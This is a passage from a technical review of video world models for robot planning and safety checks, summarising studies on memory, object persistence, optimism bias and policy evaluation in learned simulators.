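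Later work supports the distinction between a video that looks right and one that leads to the right choice. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot arm must touch a target. One model produced a sharp video of the arm reaching the target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. A second model produced a blurred, ghostly arm, yet the planner that used it picked the best action available. Across the paper's tests, video quality didn't predict which decisions were good.

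A more successful check combined the model's error on held-out data with how well the training data covers the actions being compared. On a simulated block-pushing task, average regret (how much worse the chosen action is than the best one) was 0.06 for decisions that passed the check and 0.38 for the rest.

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) provides more direct evidence that world models are more useful when their videos closely follow the actions they are given. A slight change in a gripper's approach can decide whether it grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away. The method therefore adds known random disturbances to a robot's actions and trains the world model so that its videos change with the disturbances as the real recordings do. Choosing actions with the retrained models improved task success by up to 8.3%. On one real robot set-up, the correlation between policies' success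 rates in the model and in reality rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

General accuracy is a less reliable guide to planning performance. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that cutting a small model's one-step error by 93% in one environment improved planning less than cutting it by 0.3% did in another.

### Extra training, more rollouts and better scoring

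Off-the-shelf video models mostly take text prompts, which are an imprecise way to specify a turn of 22.5 degrees. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained several of them further on clips from scenes not used in the tests, labelled with the agent's moves. With about 40,000 clips, the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 improved from 58.26% to 62.61% in recognition and from 38.19% to 45.14% in image-goal navigation. SVD, a smaller model, gained about three percentage points in each, but the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 hardly improved. The extra training also makes the models familiar with the simulator's indoor scenes, so better control may not be the only reason for the gains.

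Training on more clips raised Wan2.1's recognition score further, from 60.25% with 400 clips to 63.34% with 80,000. A newer model, pretrained on much more video, did about as well as Wan2.1 after both had trained on 40,000 clips. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding clips labelled with actions is more worthwhile than using a more advanced video generator.

Raising the average number of rollouts per recognition episode from 3 to 11 also raised the success rate with SVD from 53.36% to 60.98%. This is compatible with the danger of keeping the best of many rollouts, because the agent normally compares only two plans at each decision, so a plan has little chance of winning by luck. SVD also scores 60.98% in the main comparison, so the experiment seems to stop at the ordinary setting rather than extend to a heavy search, where Kim and colleagues warn that over-optimism about some plans becomes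 more likely.

How the agent scores the videos also limits how much they help it. In image-goal navigation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's judgement with a simple rule that picks the plan whose predicted view looks most like the goal photograph. Without any change to the world models' memory, success rose from 43.05% to 47.92% with SVD and from 45.14% to 48.61% with Wan2.1. The Wan2.1 result is higher than the best result in the main comparison.

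A planner can fail to benefit even from a perfect simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let vision-language agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment, which can't lose an object or wrongly undo a change. Outside the GPT-5 family, most agents did worse on average with the simulator than without it. The agents could choose when to simulate but often didn't, and when they did, they misread some of the results. So when an agent gains little from a learned world model, the model's failure to keep track of objects is only one possible cause.

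### What the experiments say about memory

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that the video models simulate short-term changes but struggle over long horizons because they have a limited ability to accumulate past observations. They recommend adding a memory of the scene and of the episode. The diagnosis is plausible, but none of their experiments isolates memory as the cause of a failed episode.

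The closest test in World-in-World compares the panorama with an ordinary front view. A model that receives only the front view has to generate whatever is behind the agent without having seen it, while a model with the panorama can copy it. If missing information about the surroundings were the main problem, the panorama should help consistently. These are the success rates in image-goal navigation.

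| Model, after extra training | Front view | Panorama |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | 38.19% | 43.05% |
| Wan2.1 | 48.61% | 45.14% |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 40.97% | 38.89% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 40.97% | 41.67% |

The panorama helped two models and hurt the other two. Zhang and colleagues suspect that detail lost in converting panoramas to ordinary views cancelled some of the benefit. With 144 episodes per score, differences of a few points could also be due to chance. A panorama shows only what surrounds the agent now, so even a consistent gain wouldn't have shown that remembering the previous room helps.

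These tasks offer few opportunities for a model's forgetting to harm the agent's plans. In the three tasks set in homes, the agent only moves and looks. It doesn't pick anything up or open any doors, so it makes no changes that the model could forget. The rollouts are also short. Five forward moves cover one metre, and the agent replans from a real view after carrying out three of them. Forgetting would affect the agent's choice only if an object disappeared within those few moves and its disappearance changed which plan scored highest.

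The recognition task also filters out one kind of error. A segmentation program tracks the target through the generated video, and the agent doesn't receive frames from before the target comes into view. If the model loses the target at the start of a rollout, the agent gets fewer extra frames instead of misleading ones that show an empty wall.

The arm does change the scene, but each rollout with the vision-language planner covers only five actions, and the real camera then shows where everything is.

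### When the video itself is the plan

In World-in-World, the agent already has a plan and the video shows its likely result. Another approach uses a video model to generate the plan itself, as a video that starts with the current scene and ends with the goal. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026) found in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* that these videos often contain impossible steps. The agent may be in two places at once, jump straight to the goal or pass through a solid block, or the block may change shape.

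These plans were tested on two simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in Wall, it has to get around a barrier. The simplest way to get actions from a video is to work out which action would lead from each frame to the next, but this fails when no action would produce the next frame.

Their own method, GVP-WM, checks the film against DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the effect of each action and was trained in the same environment. Starting from the path in the film, it adjusts the path and the actions together:

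$$\min_{z,\,a}\; \lambda_v \sum_{t} L_{\text{video}}(z_t, z_t^{\text{video}}) + \lambda_g L_{\text{goal}}(z_T, z_g) + \lambda_r \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{t+1} = f(z_{t-H:t}, a_{t-H:t})$$

$z_t$ holds the features of the scene at step $t$ of the adjusted path, $z_t^{\text{video}}$ holds the features of the corresponding video frame, and $z_g$ holds the features of the goal. The actions are $a_t$, the weights are $\lambda_v$, $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_r$, and $f$ is DINO-WM's prediction from the last few steps. The first term keeps the path close to the video, but the condition on the right allows only steps that DINO-WM predicts an action would produce. If the agent jumps across the room in the video, the path has to depart from the video at that point.

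The table gives success rates over 50 start-goal pairs, with videos generated by a model that was not trained on these tasks. The last row is for a planner that uses DINO-WM without a generated video.

| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film converted directly into actions | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Film checked against DINO-WM | 56% | 12% | 86% | 76% |
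| DINO-WM without a film | 74% | 28% | 92% | 74% |

Checking the generated videos fixed many of the shorter plans and most of those in Wall. But the planner without a video did better in three of the four settings, so most of the success is due to DINO-WM. When Ziakas and colleagues removed the video from their method, its success rate on the shorter Push-T task rose from 56% to 68%. This suggests the flawed videos were misleading the planner even after the check, though the difference is only six episodes out of 50.

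Training the video model on 100 demonstrations of the task improved its videos and reversed the result. GVP-WM then succeeded in 80% of the shorter Push-T episodes and 90% of the longer Wall episodes. It also planned faster than the planner without a video, taking 86 seconds per episode instead of 277 on the shorter Push-T task.

Ziakas and colleagues don't report success rates for each kind of impossible step, so the drop from 68% to 56% combines them all. A duplicated agent or a block that changes shape is a failure to keep track of an object, while an agent passing through the block is an error about solidity. In their examples, GVP-WM recovered from one video that showed the agent in two places but failed with another, and it failed with the videos in which the agent jumped to the goal or passed through the block. Both tasks show the whole scene from above, so none of these errors involves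 remembering something that has gone out of view.

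## Planning with and without a memory of the scene

Zhang and colleagues recommended giving the world models in World-in-World a memory of the scene, but they didn't test one. Other groups have built such memories and compared how well systems perform with and without them. Adding a 3D map to a navigation model made its predicted video much more consistent but improved the agent's choices only slightly. Memory helped more when a robot arm's task depended on something it could no longer see, such as the colour of a button under a cover.

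The effect of a memory depends on which part of the system has it. Suppose the robot from the doorway example is in the next room and planning its way back. If its world model has a memory, the rollouts show the box in the doorway and the planner picks the longer route. If only the planner has a memory, the rollouts show a clear doorway, but the planner can still rule out the short route using a stored note that the box is there. The environment also has to keep the box where the robot left it. A real building does this automatically, but a simulator may not, especially if it is a learned model.

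### A 3D map built from predicted video

*Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory in the world model. The model predicts what a robot will see as it moves through a house. It also predicts depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, so it can build a map as it goes.

1. The model takes the current frame with its depth, the map so far and the camera movement that the robot's action would cause. It generates a short video with depth.
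2. An image encoder, DINOv2, turns each frame into features.
3. A fixed calculation uses the depth and the camera's position to work out where in the house each feature belongs.
4. Features that land in the same cell of the map are combined into one.
5. When the model generates the next video, it uses attention to look up the map.

For a pixel at $(u,v)$ with depth $d$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$X = d\,R\,K^{-1}(u,v,1)^\top + t, \qquad M(g) = \max_{X \in g} F(u,v)$$

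where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ and $t$ give the camera's direction and position, and $X$ is the resulting point in the house. $F(u,v)$ holds the pixel's features, and $M(g)$ is what the map stores for cell $g$, with the maximum taken separately for each feature. A cell covers 25 by 25 centimetres of floor and is 1 metre high, so a cup and the table under it can end up in the same cell.

The map can start from frames the robot has seen, but the model then adds its predicted frames. If it predicts a sofa that doesn't exist in a room the robot has never entered, the sofa will probably still be there on the next imagined visit, making the simulation consistent but wrong.

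Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the map doesn't represent how a scene changes over time, for example when people move around a house. The map combines features by taking their maximum, which never goes down, so if new frames are merged with old ones in the same way, the features of an object that someone has taken away can remain in the map. PERSIST, the block-game model with a 3D record, does predict how its record will change.

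### More consistent video, slightly better plans

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on about 50,000 walks through roughly 1,000 simulated homes. To test its consistency, they moved the camera away and back along the same route, then compared the features of the first view with those of later views. The similarity was 63.4 for a model without a memory, 69.4 for one that used stored pictures and 81.7 for the one with the 3D map.

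For planning, an existing navigation policy called NoMaD proposed 8 or 16 routes. The world model generated a short video of each route, and the planner picked the one whose video ended with the frame most like a picture of the goal. The table shows how closely the robot's final position and heading matched the correct ones, along with two measures of how far its path was from the correct path.

| Method | Final position and heading (higher is better) | Error over the whole path | Error from step to step |
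|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD alone | 36.8 ± 1.2 | 4.94 | 4.86 |
| 8 routes, no map | 59.7 ± 3.5 | 4.82 | 3.62 |
| 8 routes, with map | 62.5 ± 3.5 | 4.80 | 3.58 |
| 16 routes, no map | 68.7 ± 1.4 | 4.54 | 3.51 |
| 16 routes, with map | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 4.47 | 3.28 |

The map raised the final score by 2.8 points with 8 routes and 2.1 points with 16. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and there were only three runs. Without the map, doubling the number of routes raised the score by 9.0 points. The map's clearest gain was in the step-to-step error with 16 routes, which fell from 3.51 to 3.28.

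The map may make little difference because the rollouts are short, as in World-in-World. Each predicted video is eight frames long, so planning seldom requires the map. The map should matter more on a route that turns a corner back into a room the robot left earlier.

The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the proposed routes and the rule for choosing between them stay the same. The model without a map is a version of an earlier system, Navigation World Model, that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt on the same video generator. But it may also lack the depth predictions, which help on their own. In the consistency test, the model with a map scored 77.8 without depth and 81.7 with it. Because nothing in these homes moves, the experiment tests only whether the model remembers a fixed scene, not whether it would keep track of a box that the robot had put down.

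Two further experiments provide less evidence about the map's effect. In one, the planner used the cross-entropy method to search over individual moves instead of ranking NoMaD's routes. It reached a final score of 87.5, about 17 points higher than with ranking. The map was present both times, so the gain comes from the search.

In the other experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the map a few pictures of an unfamiliar house and trained a navigation policy further on rollouts from the model. They report that the policy improved and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The pictures also give the model information about how the new house looks, so the improvement can't be attributed to persistence alone.

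### Memory in a system that works on video

An agent has more to remember in longer tasks. *WorldGuide* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates video of procedures such as cooking fried rice, starting from one picture and a goal. A vision-language model, the planner, chooses the next action, and a video model, the executor, generates a clip of it. The planner then processes the clip and either chooses another action or marks the task complete.

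The planner and the executor both have some memory. The planner receives the last three actions and their clips. The executor can use compressed versions of up to 1,366 earlier frames, with the older ones mostly stored in less detail. Together, these take up no more room than eight frames at full resolution. Deria and colleagues switched off only the executor's memory and left the trained weights of both parts unchanged. They tested this on 980 tasks from their own benchmark and 294 from another, Video-CraftBench.

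| Measure | WorldGuide Bench, no memory | WorldGuide Bench, memory | Video-CraftBench, no memory | Video-CraftBench, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 27.56% | 33.33% | 29.78% | 47.69% |
| Completion of required sub-goals | 55.36 | 62.85 | 39.62 | 57.42 |
| Unnecessary repetition (lower is better) | 4.39 | 6.06 | 4.10 | 17.08 |

Task success rose by 5.77 percentage points on the first benchmark and 17.91 on the second. The planner was the same in both versions, so the executor's memory must account for the difference. But old frames show the look of the kitchen and the camera angle as well as the locations of objects, and the executor may use all of this. An executor trained with a memory may also produce worse clips without one simply because it wasn't trained that way.

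The memory probably improved the clips more than it improved the planner's choices. On WorldGuide Bench, a language model judged that 91.75% of the planner's action sequences would achieve the goal if carried out correctly, yet only 33.33% of the videos showed the task completed. When the executor was given reference actions instead of the planner's, success rose only to 38.82%. Most of the failures therefore seem to occur when the executor turns a reasonable action into video.

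Changing the planner's input made a bigger difference. When Deria and colleagues withheld the generated clips, the planner had only the goal and its earlier actions, with no record of what had happened after each action. Success on WorldGuide Bench was then 14.72%.

Repetition got worse with memory, especially on Video-CraftBench. This may be partly because a video that completes more steps has more chances to repeat one. The version whose planner couldn't see the clips hardly repeated anything (0.08), but it also completed far fewer tasks.

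Success here means that Gemini, used as an automatic judge, rated the task in the video as finished. As with the pasta example from PAN 2, nobody tried the actions in a real kitchen.

### Robot arms and hidden objects

Experiments with robot arms provide more direct evidence. In an early example, *Out of Sight, Still in Mind*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added hidden objects to the state from which a robot starts planning. The robot sees the scene as a cloud of 3D points, and a video tracker gives every object an identity. When an object disappears from view, the system predicts where it is now and puts it back into the state. If the robot drops an apple into a pitcher and then moves the pitcher, the apple's predicted position moves too.

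One version, DOOM (Direct Occluded Object Memory), puts back the hidden object's points. The other, LOOM, puts back the learned model's internal description of the object. In both, the memory is part of the agent's record of the present, although the learned model keeps it up to date. Both use the same planning method as an earlier system that couldn't represent hidden objects.

Huang and colleagues compared these with a network that accumulates the past in its internal numbers. In simulation, it planned well with four objects but struggled with more. Its success also dropped sharply if the robot handled even one other object while the target was hidden. In one example, a shelf hid a mug after the robot had pushed the mug, and the robot had to move an orange to reach the goal. The robot with the explicit memory did so, but the robot with the network moved an apple instead.

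Poor memory led to a wrong action here, although the comparison isn't perfectly even. The training data never included handling another object while the target was hidden, which disadvantages a network that has to learn what to remember. The tracker also identifies each object, which helps the robot distinguish a new object from an old one.

On a real robot, DOOM succeeded in 33 of 35 trials and LOOM in 32. Huang and colleagues list the earlier system at 0 of 35, because it can't plan for a hidden object. That score follows from the task design, so it doesn't measure how much harm forgetting does in ordinary work.

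### Finding the right button

In *Memory as Plans* (2026), Zhao, Xie and colleagues combined a memory with a video world model in a system called MaP-WAM. In their Find Button task, a robot arm sees a set of coloured buttons. Covers then hide the buttons, and a person shows the robot a colour on a whiteboard. The robot has to open the cover over the button of that colour. It succeeded in 88% of 50 trials.

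MaP-WAM divides a task into segments. After each segment, it stores the instruction it followed and eight frames of what really happened. A language model uses the stored instructions and a few of the stored frames to choose the next instruction. The world model uses all the stored frames to generate a short video of how the next segment should look. A separate executor moves the arm to match this video and hands control back when it estimates that the segment is at least 95% complete.

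The memory therefore sits in the planner, which includes the world model. The executor works from only the current view and the plan, which keeps it fast. When Zhao and colleagues gave the executor the whole history, each batch of actions took about four times as long after 1,500 frames, and the graphics processor ran out of memory at 1,700.

To find out what the memory contributes, Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model with one that used only the current view, and kept the design of the other parts the same. Success fell on both simulated tasks, and the generated plans often showed the wrong object, colour or position. The language model still had its instructions and frames, but evidently these weren't enough to make up for the loss.

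The MaP-WAM experiment comes closest, among those with video world models, to showing that forgetting causes bad decisions. Without the stored frames, the world model plans for the wrong object, and the executor follows that plan. But MaP-WAM follows a single generated video instead of comparing rollouts, so the result may not apply to decision-time planning.

The two tasks also need different kinds of memory. In Observe and Pick Up, the robot has to use what it saw earlier to pick the right object. In Swap T, it exchanges two T-shaped blocks, so it has to remember where each block was at the start. A model with perfect object persistence would track the blocks' current positions but could still lose their starting positions.

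The table compares MaP-WAM with two other systems on some of the nine tasks in RMBench, a simulated benchmark for memory. LingBot-VA keeps a growing history of everything it has seen, while π0.5 has no long-term memory.

| Task | π0.5 | LingBot-VA | MaP-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and Pick Up | 9% | 3% | 19% |
| Rearrange Blocks | 13% | 100% | 66% |
| Swap T | 15% | 88% | 96% |
| Battery Try | 16% | 41% | 82% |
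| Blocks Ranking Try | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| Press Button | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 10.4% | 77.1% | 83.3% |

Most of these tasks require memory, since the designers chose them for that reason, but memory isn't always sufficient. MaP-WAM fails four times out of five in Observe and Pick Up, which involves dozens of kinds of object and only 50 demonstrations. In Rearrange Blocks, it does much worse than the system with the full history. The three systems also differ in many ways besides memory, so the table can't show how much of any gap is due to memory.

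In Press Button, the robot has to track its progress because pressing and releasing look almost the same. MaP-WAM gives its executor a running estimate of progress, and without that input its success on this task fell from 96% to 18%. A similar task on the real arm required the robot to read two numbers, press two buttons the corresponding number of times, and then confirm. It succeeded in 68% of 50 trials. Counting presses is a form of state tracking, but it doesn't require tracking objects that are out of view.

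### When the environment loses the pan

An agent can't use an object that its environment has deleted, even if its memory is perfect. *WORLDEDGE* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated house that grows one room at a time while keeping the objects and changes from earlier tasks. In one run, the fourth task left a pan on a kitchen island, and the fifth was to move the same pan to a cabinet in a new kitchenette, which took nine actions. When the house was refurnished between the two tasks, the pan was gone and the planning program could no longer do the fifth task.

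This comparison changes little besides the environment's memory. No plan could have worked because the pan was missing from the house itself, so the program's failure didn't come from a false belief. The example is more relevant to learned models used as simulators, where an agent could learn not to go back for the pan, as in the furnace example from Minecraft.

Shan and colleagues also measured how often losing track of earlier changes to the scene would alter a plan. For each new task, they reran the planning program with the objects in the house back in their original places. They counted the task as dependent on the past if the program could no longer start it or produced a different plan. Of the medium and hard tasks their system proposed, 97.5% met this criterion.

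That figure is so high because the system asks a language model for tasks that build on earlier changes. When tasks came from fixed templates that ignored the history, only 13.3% depended on it. The measure also counts small differences, such as picking up a bottle from the floor instead of a table. It shows how often forgetting would change a plan, but not how much worse the new plan would be. For a household robot, the share could be near either end of this range, depending on how its owner uses it.

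A persistent house didn't help robots that lacked basic skills. Shan and colleagues ran five learned robot policies through sequences of tasks without resetting the house, and none fully completed a task. A language model that called ready-made skills for moving, picking up and placing completed 60.4% of the tasks. Navigation and placement caused most of its failures.

Four video world models were tested on the same houses, where each had to simulate a 30-second walk through a room. The models reproduced between 24.6% and 44.0% of the objects, compared with 83.9% for a reference video from the simulator. However, each model started from a single frame, so it may never have been shown some of the objects it missed.

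### Updating a memory after a change

A memory can also be accurate but out of date. Sinha's *MapShift* separates three abilities that an ordinary test mixes together: remembering the place as it was, updating that memory after a change, and planning with the updated memory. Suppose a robot has explored a building and someone then locks a corridor. The robot may remember the corridor perfectly and still plan a route through it. Or it may notice the lock but fail to find another way round.

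The MapShift benchmark first lets an agent explore an environment without reward. It then changes one thing about the environment, such as its distances, its connections, how things behave or what things mean, and gives the agent tasks in the changed version. It tests the whole agent, regardless of where the agent stores its memory.

Sinha measured how much better an agent does if it updates its beliefs. The advantage was 0.102 in the original environment, 0.304 when connections had changed, and 0.724 when meanings had changed. Tests in an unchanged environment therefore understated the value of updating by factors of about three and seven. In some of the planning tasks, the choice of test also changed which method performed best. The figures come from a deterministic diagnostic, so they are better evidence about the tests than about any particular learned model.

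The homes in Zhou and colleagues' experiments don't change, so a model that could never revise its map would have done just as well. MaP-WAM adds real frames to its memory after each segment, but in Find Button the colours under the covers stay the same. DOOM and LOOM update their memory of hidden objects, but only for changes the robot causes.

A stricter experiment could use a procedure that Yu and colleagues propose for judging world models, in which a simulator is reset to the same state so that different actions can be tried from it. For this experiment, researchers could choose a state reached after something had changed out of view, then run the same planner from it with its world model's memory on, off or corrected. Comparing the planner's actions and their real results across these runs would measure the effect of the memory. Yu and colleagues would also include policies optimised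 inside the world model, like the Doom agent's.

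## Safety checks that run inside a learned model

Developers also use world models to check existing plans and policies by looking for trouble in a simulated run. If the model predicts trouble that wouldn't happen, the check rejects a safe plan and the robot loses some time, but if the model misses trouble that would happen, the check passes a dangerous plan.

A policy tested inside a learned model can look worse than it is if the model forgets the cup a robot has to fetch, or better than it is if the model forgets an obstacle.

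### Replaying actions with a known outcome

One way to test such a check is to give the model actions that a robot has already carried out, because the true outcome is on record. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models and 335 recorded episodes, in which robots or human hands pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain many attempts, roughly 40% of which fail. The model receives the first picture and the full list of movements, and must predict everything that follows without seeing another real picture.

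In one example, the real gripper misses a fruit, but the model shows it holding the fruit. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the model showed a failure as a success. Their outcome score counts those errors together with successes shown as failures. At the end of each attempt, GPT-5.5 checks the predicted picture against short statements about the real one, such as which fruit is in which basket.

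The table gives results for the five models tested on AgiBot's G2 robot while people operated it. The overall score averages the scores for the outcomes, the positions of the arm and objects, and how accurately the model draws them. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 s | Outcomes, whole episode | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
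| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |

The whole-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so the later parts must have scored even lower. For Cosmos 3, the remaining minute and a half would average about 17. Some of the drop comes from counting one mistake many times, since a fruit that the model puts in the wrong basket early can stay there for the rest of the episode. But errors can also persist in a safety check run inside the model, because no real observation arrives to correct them.

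The number of earlier frames a model uses doesn't obviously explain which models held up. Of those that did, GE-Sim 2.0 continues from four earlier frames spread over the past, and Cosmos 3 from only one. Ctrl-World uses six and lost 19 points, while IRASim uses one and lost 14.

The models drew the arm much more accurately than the objects it handled. For position, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Each model receives the arm's movements as input, so it mainly has to predict what happens to the objects. A low object score doesn't show whether the object vanished or ended up in the wrong place.

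A wrong prediction can look convincing if it gets the arm's motion right. In one rollout, the arm's predicted path was close to the real one, but the model predicted that a drawer would stay open when the robot had actually closed it.

### Why failures turn into successes

Most recordings of robots show someone completing a task, so a gripper that approaches a cup nearly always ends up holding it. A model trained on these recordings can predict the end of a clip from the first frame alone, without learning that a slightly different movement would have missed. Training does not penalize this shortcut, because the recordings rarely show two different actions from the same starting point.

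Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the result as a prediction with two factors:

$$p(\text{video} \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid o, a)$$

where $o$ is the first picture and $a$ the actions. The first factor favours whatever usually follows such a picture, which is success. The second carries the effect of the actions, and if it is weak, a bad action can't overturn the expectation of success. They call the share of true failures that a model shows as successes its optimism bias.

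Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations with actions altered to cause a failure, for instance by opening the gripper too early. After further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its videos, up from 14%. But the share of failures that its videos still showed as failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to training on successful demonstrations. They are probably right, but the 48.7% makes the original model look better than it was. A model that rarely shows a completed task will also rarely show a false completion, whatever it has learned about bad actions. The percentages also seem to come from only about 40 cases per model.

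A model can keep track of objects and still have the bias. Kling 3.0 Omni scored 100 for keeping an object's identity when something passed in front of it, but preserved only 35.9% of failures.

A better test compares a model's predictions for good and bad actions from the same start. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations partway through and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On 484 failures in one set of simulated tasks, a model trained further on the official data predicted success about 80% of the time, and it gave successful and failing actions almost the same score. In four training runs that included the altered actions and their actual outcomes, the 80% rate fell to between 30% and 43%.

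After the repair, the model flagged more successes as failures. In the run that Xu and colleagues report in most detail, that share rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model missed only 2.5% of failures but also flagged 99% of successes, which would make it useless as a check. Predicting failure better didn't improve control, either. Average task success was 96.6% after the repair, compared with 98.7% for the original model and 96.8% for one given the same amount of extra training on the official data alone.

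They also tested the repair on a real robot arm moving a cup. Three people judged the predicted videos for 15 failing actions and classed eight as successes before the repair and none after it.

Training on successes doesn't always have this effect. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows that a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one robot dataset still generates realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target. This may be an easier case, though, because the failure is already visible in the arm's movement, while a slightly loose grip looks almost the same as a good one until the cup slips.

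A model can be even more misleading when its data contain no failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a simulator for a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded steps, none of which was a fall. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in this learned simulator, but in all 80 episodes when the researchers ran them in a physics simulator. A check that counted falls in the learned simulator would have passed all of these policies. Part of the reason is that the policies had trained in the learned simulator and, like the Doom agent, had moved into situations where its errors favoured them.

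### Testing policies in generated video

Testing policies in a world model can be useful even when some rollouts are wrong. A developer comparing several versions of a policy mainly wants to know which is best, and a flawed simulator may still rank them correctly.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* gives good evidence that checks inside a learned model can work. The Google DeepMind researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The policy acted on video from a version of Veo 2 trained on robot data, and people judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including later tests with altered scenes. The simulated results ranked the eight versions accurately, and predicted success rates rose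 with the real ones.

To measure errors in the ranking, they used

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\right]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, the formula finds the most serious mistake in the ranking, measured by the real gap between the two policies that the model swapped. It then averages these gaps. The same measure works for ranking conditions. When the researchers changed the background, added distracting objects or swapped the object to be handled, Veo ranked the changes by difficulty with an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although that figure comes from only a few conditions.

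This simulator underestimated the real success rates overall, possibly in part because of artefacts in its videos. Contact with small objects was often hard to simulate, and in one example a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, which gave the model little time to lose information about the scene. The researchers list consistent videos of a minute or more as a goal for later work.

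A good ranking is compatible with a strong bias. Let $f$ be a policy's real failure rate, $b$ the share of failures that the model shows as successes, and $c$ the share of successes that it shows as failures. The failure rate in the model is then

$$\hat f = (1-b)\,f + c\,(1-f)$$

If $b$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0, a policy that fails in 10% of real episodes appears to fail in 2%, and one that fails in 20% appears to fail in 4%. The ranking is correct, but the apparent failure rates and the gap between them are a fifth of their real size. Anyone using these rates to judge whether either policy is safe enough would underestimate the risk. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports this pattern in two world models, which overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy.

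The model can also rank policies in the wrong order, because $b$ may differ between them. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of episodes by dropping things in plain view, and the model shows 80% of these failures. Another fails in 15% by leaving something on a lit hob and turning away, and the model shows only 10% of those. The first then appears to fail in 8% of episodes and the second in 1.5%, so the second looks safer even though it fails more often, because its mistakes happen out of view.

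In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared how policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in the usual environment. They found that a world model can agree with the usual environment on success rates but differ on how policies fail. In one set of simulated tasks, all seven models were poor at predicting how policies differ in the stage of the task at which they fail, including the model that best tracked the policies' success rates.

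They also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy's success rate drop. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the models understated the drop. This matters more for safety than the ranking does, because a developer needs to know where a policy stops working.

Simulated tests are more reliable for finding dangers than for ruling them out. The DeepMind researchers edited hazards into pictures of real scenes and ran a policy in the resulting simulations. In one simulation, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary test with props, but a missed hazard goes unnoticed. The two confirmed examples show that the method finds real problems, but not how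 many it misses.

The DeepMind team plans to replace the people who judge its videos with vision-language models, which may not be reliable enough yet. Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such judges with people on 468 robot videos in *WFM-Eval*. The best judge was right about task completion 74.4% of the time. Some judges passed too many videos and others too few, and combining them didn't cancel the errors. Objects in the videos also appeared or vanished without cause, so an automatic judge could be checking a scene from which a dangerous object had already disappeared.

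### Filters that veto actions

While a robot is working, a safety filter checks each action that its policy proposes and replaces those that could lead to a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a version that works inside a world model, so it can cover failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as a spill. The filter takes the model's latent state as input, which in one experiment was a list of 544 numbers.

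Building a filter takes two steps. First, people label recorded pictures as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a safety margin $\ell(z)$ from the latent state $z$, with negative values for failures. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses imagined rollouts to learn the value

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the worst margin that the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as possible. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts a failure that no action can prevent.

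While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and computes that state's value. If the value is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned. *AnySafe* (2025) tests the sign of this value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a threshold above zero that a user can set for extra caution.

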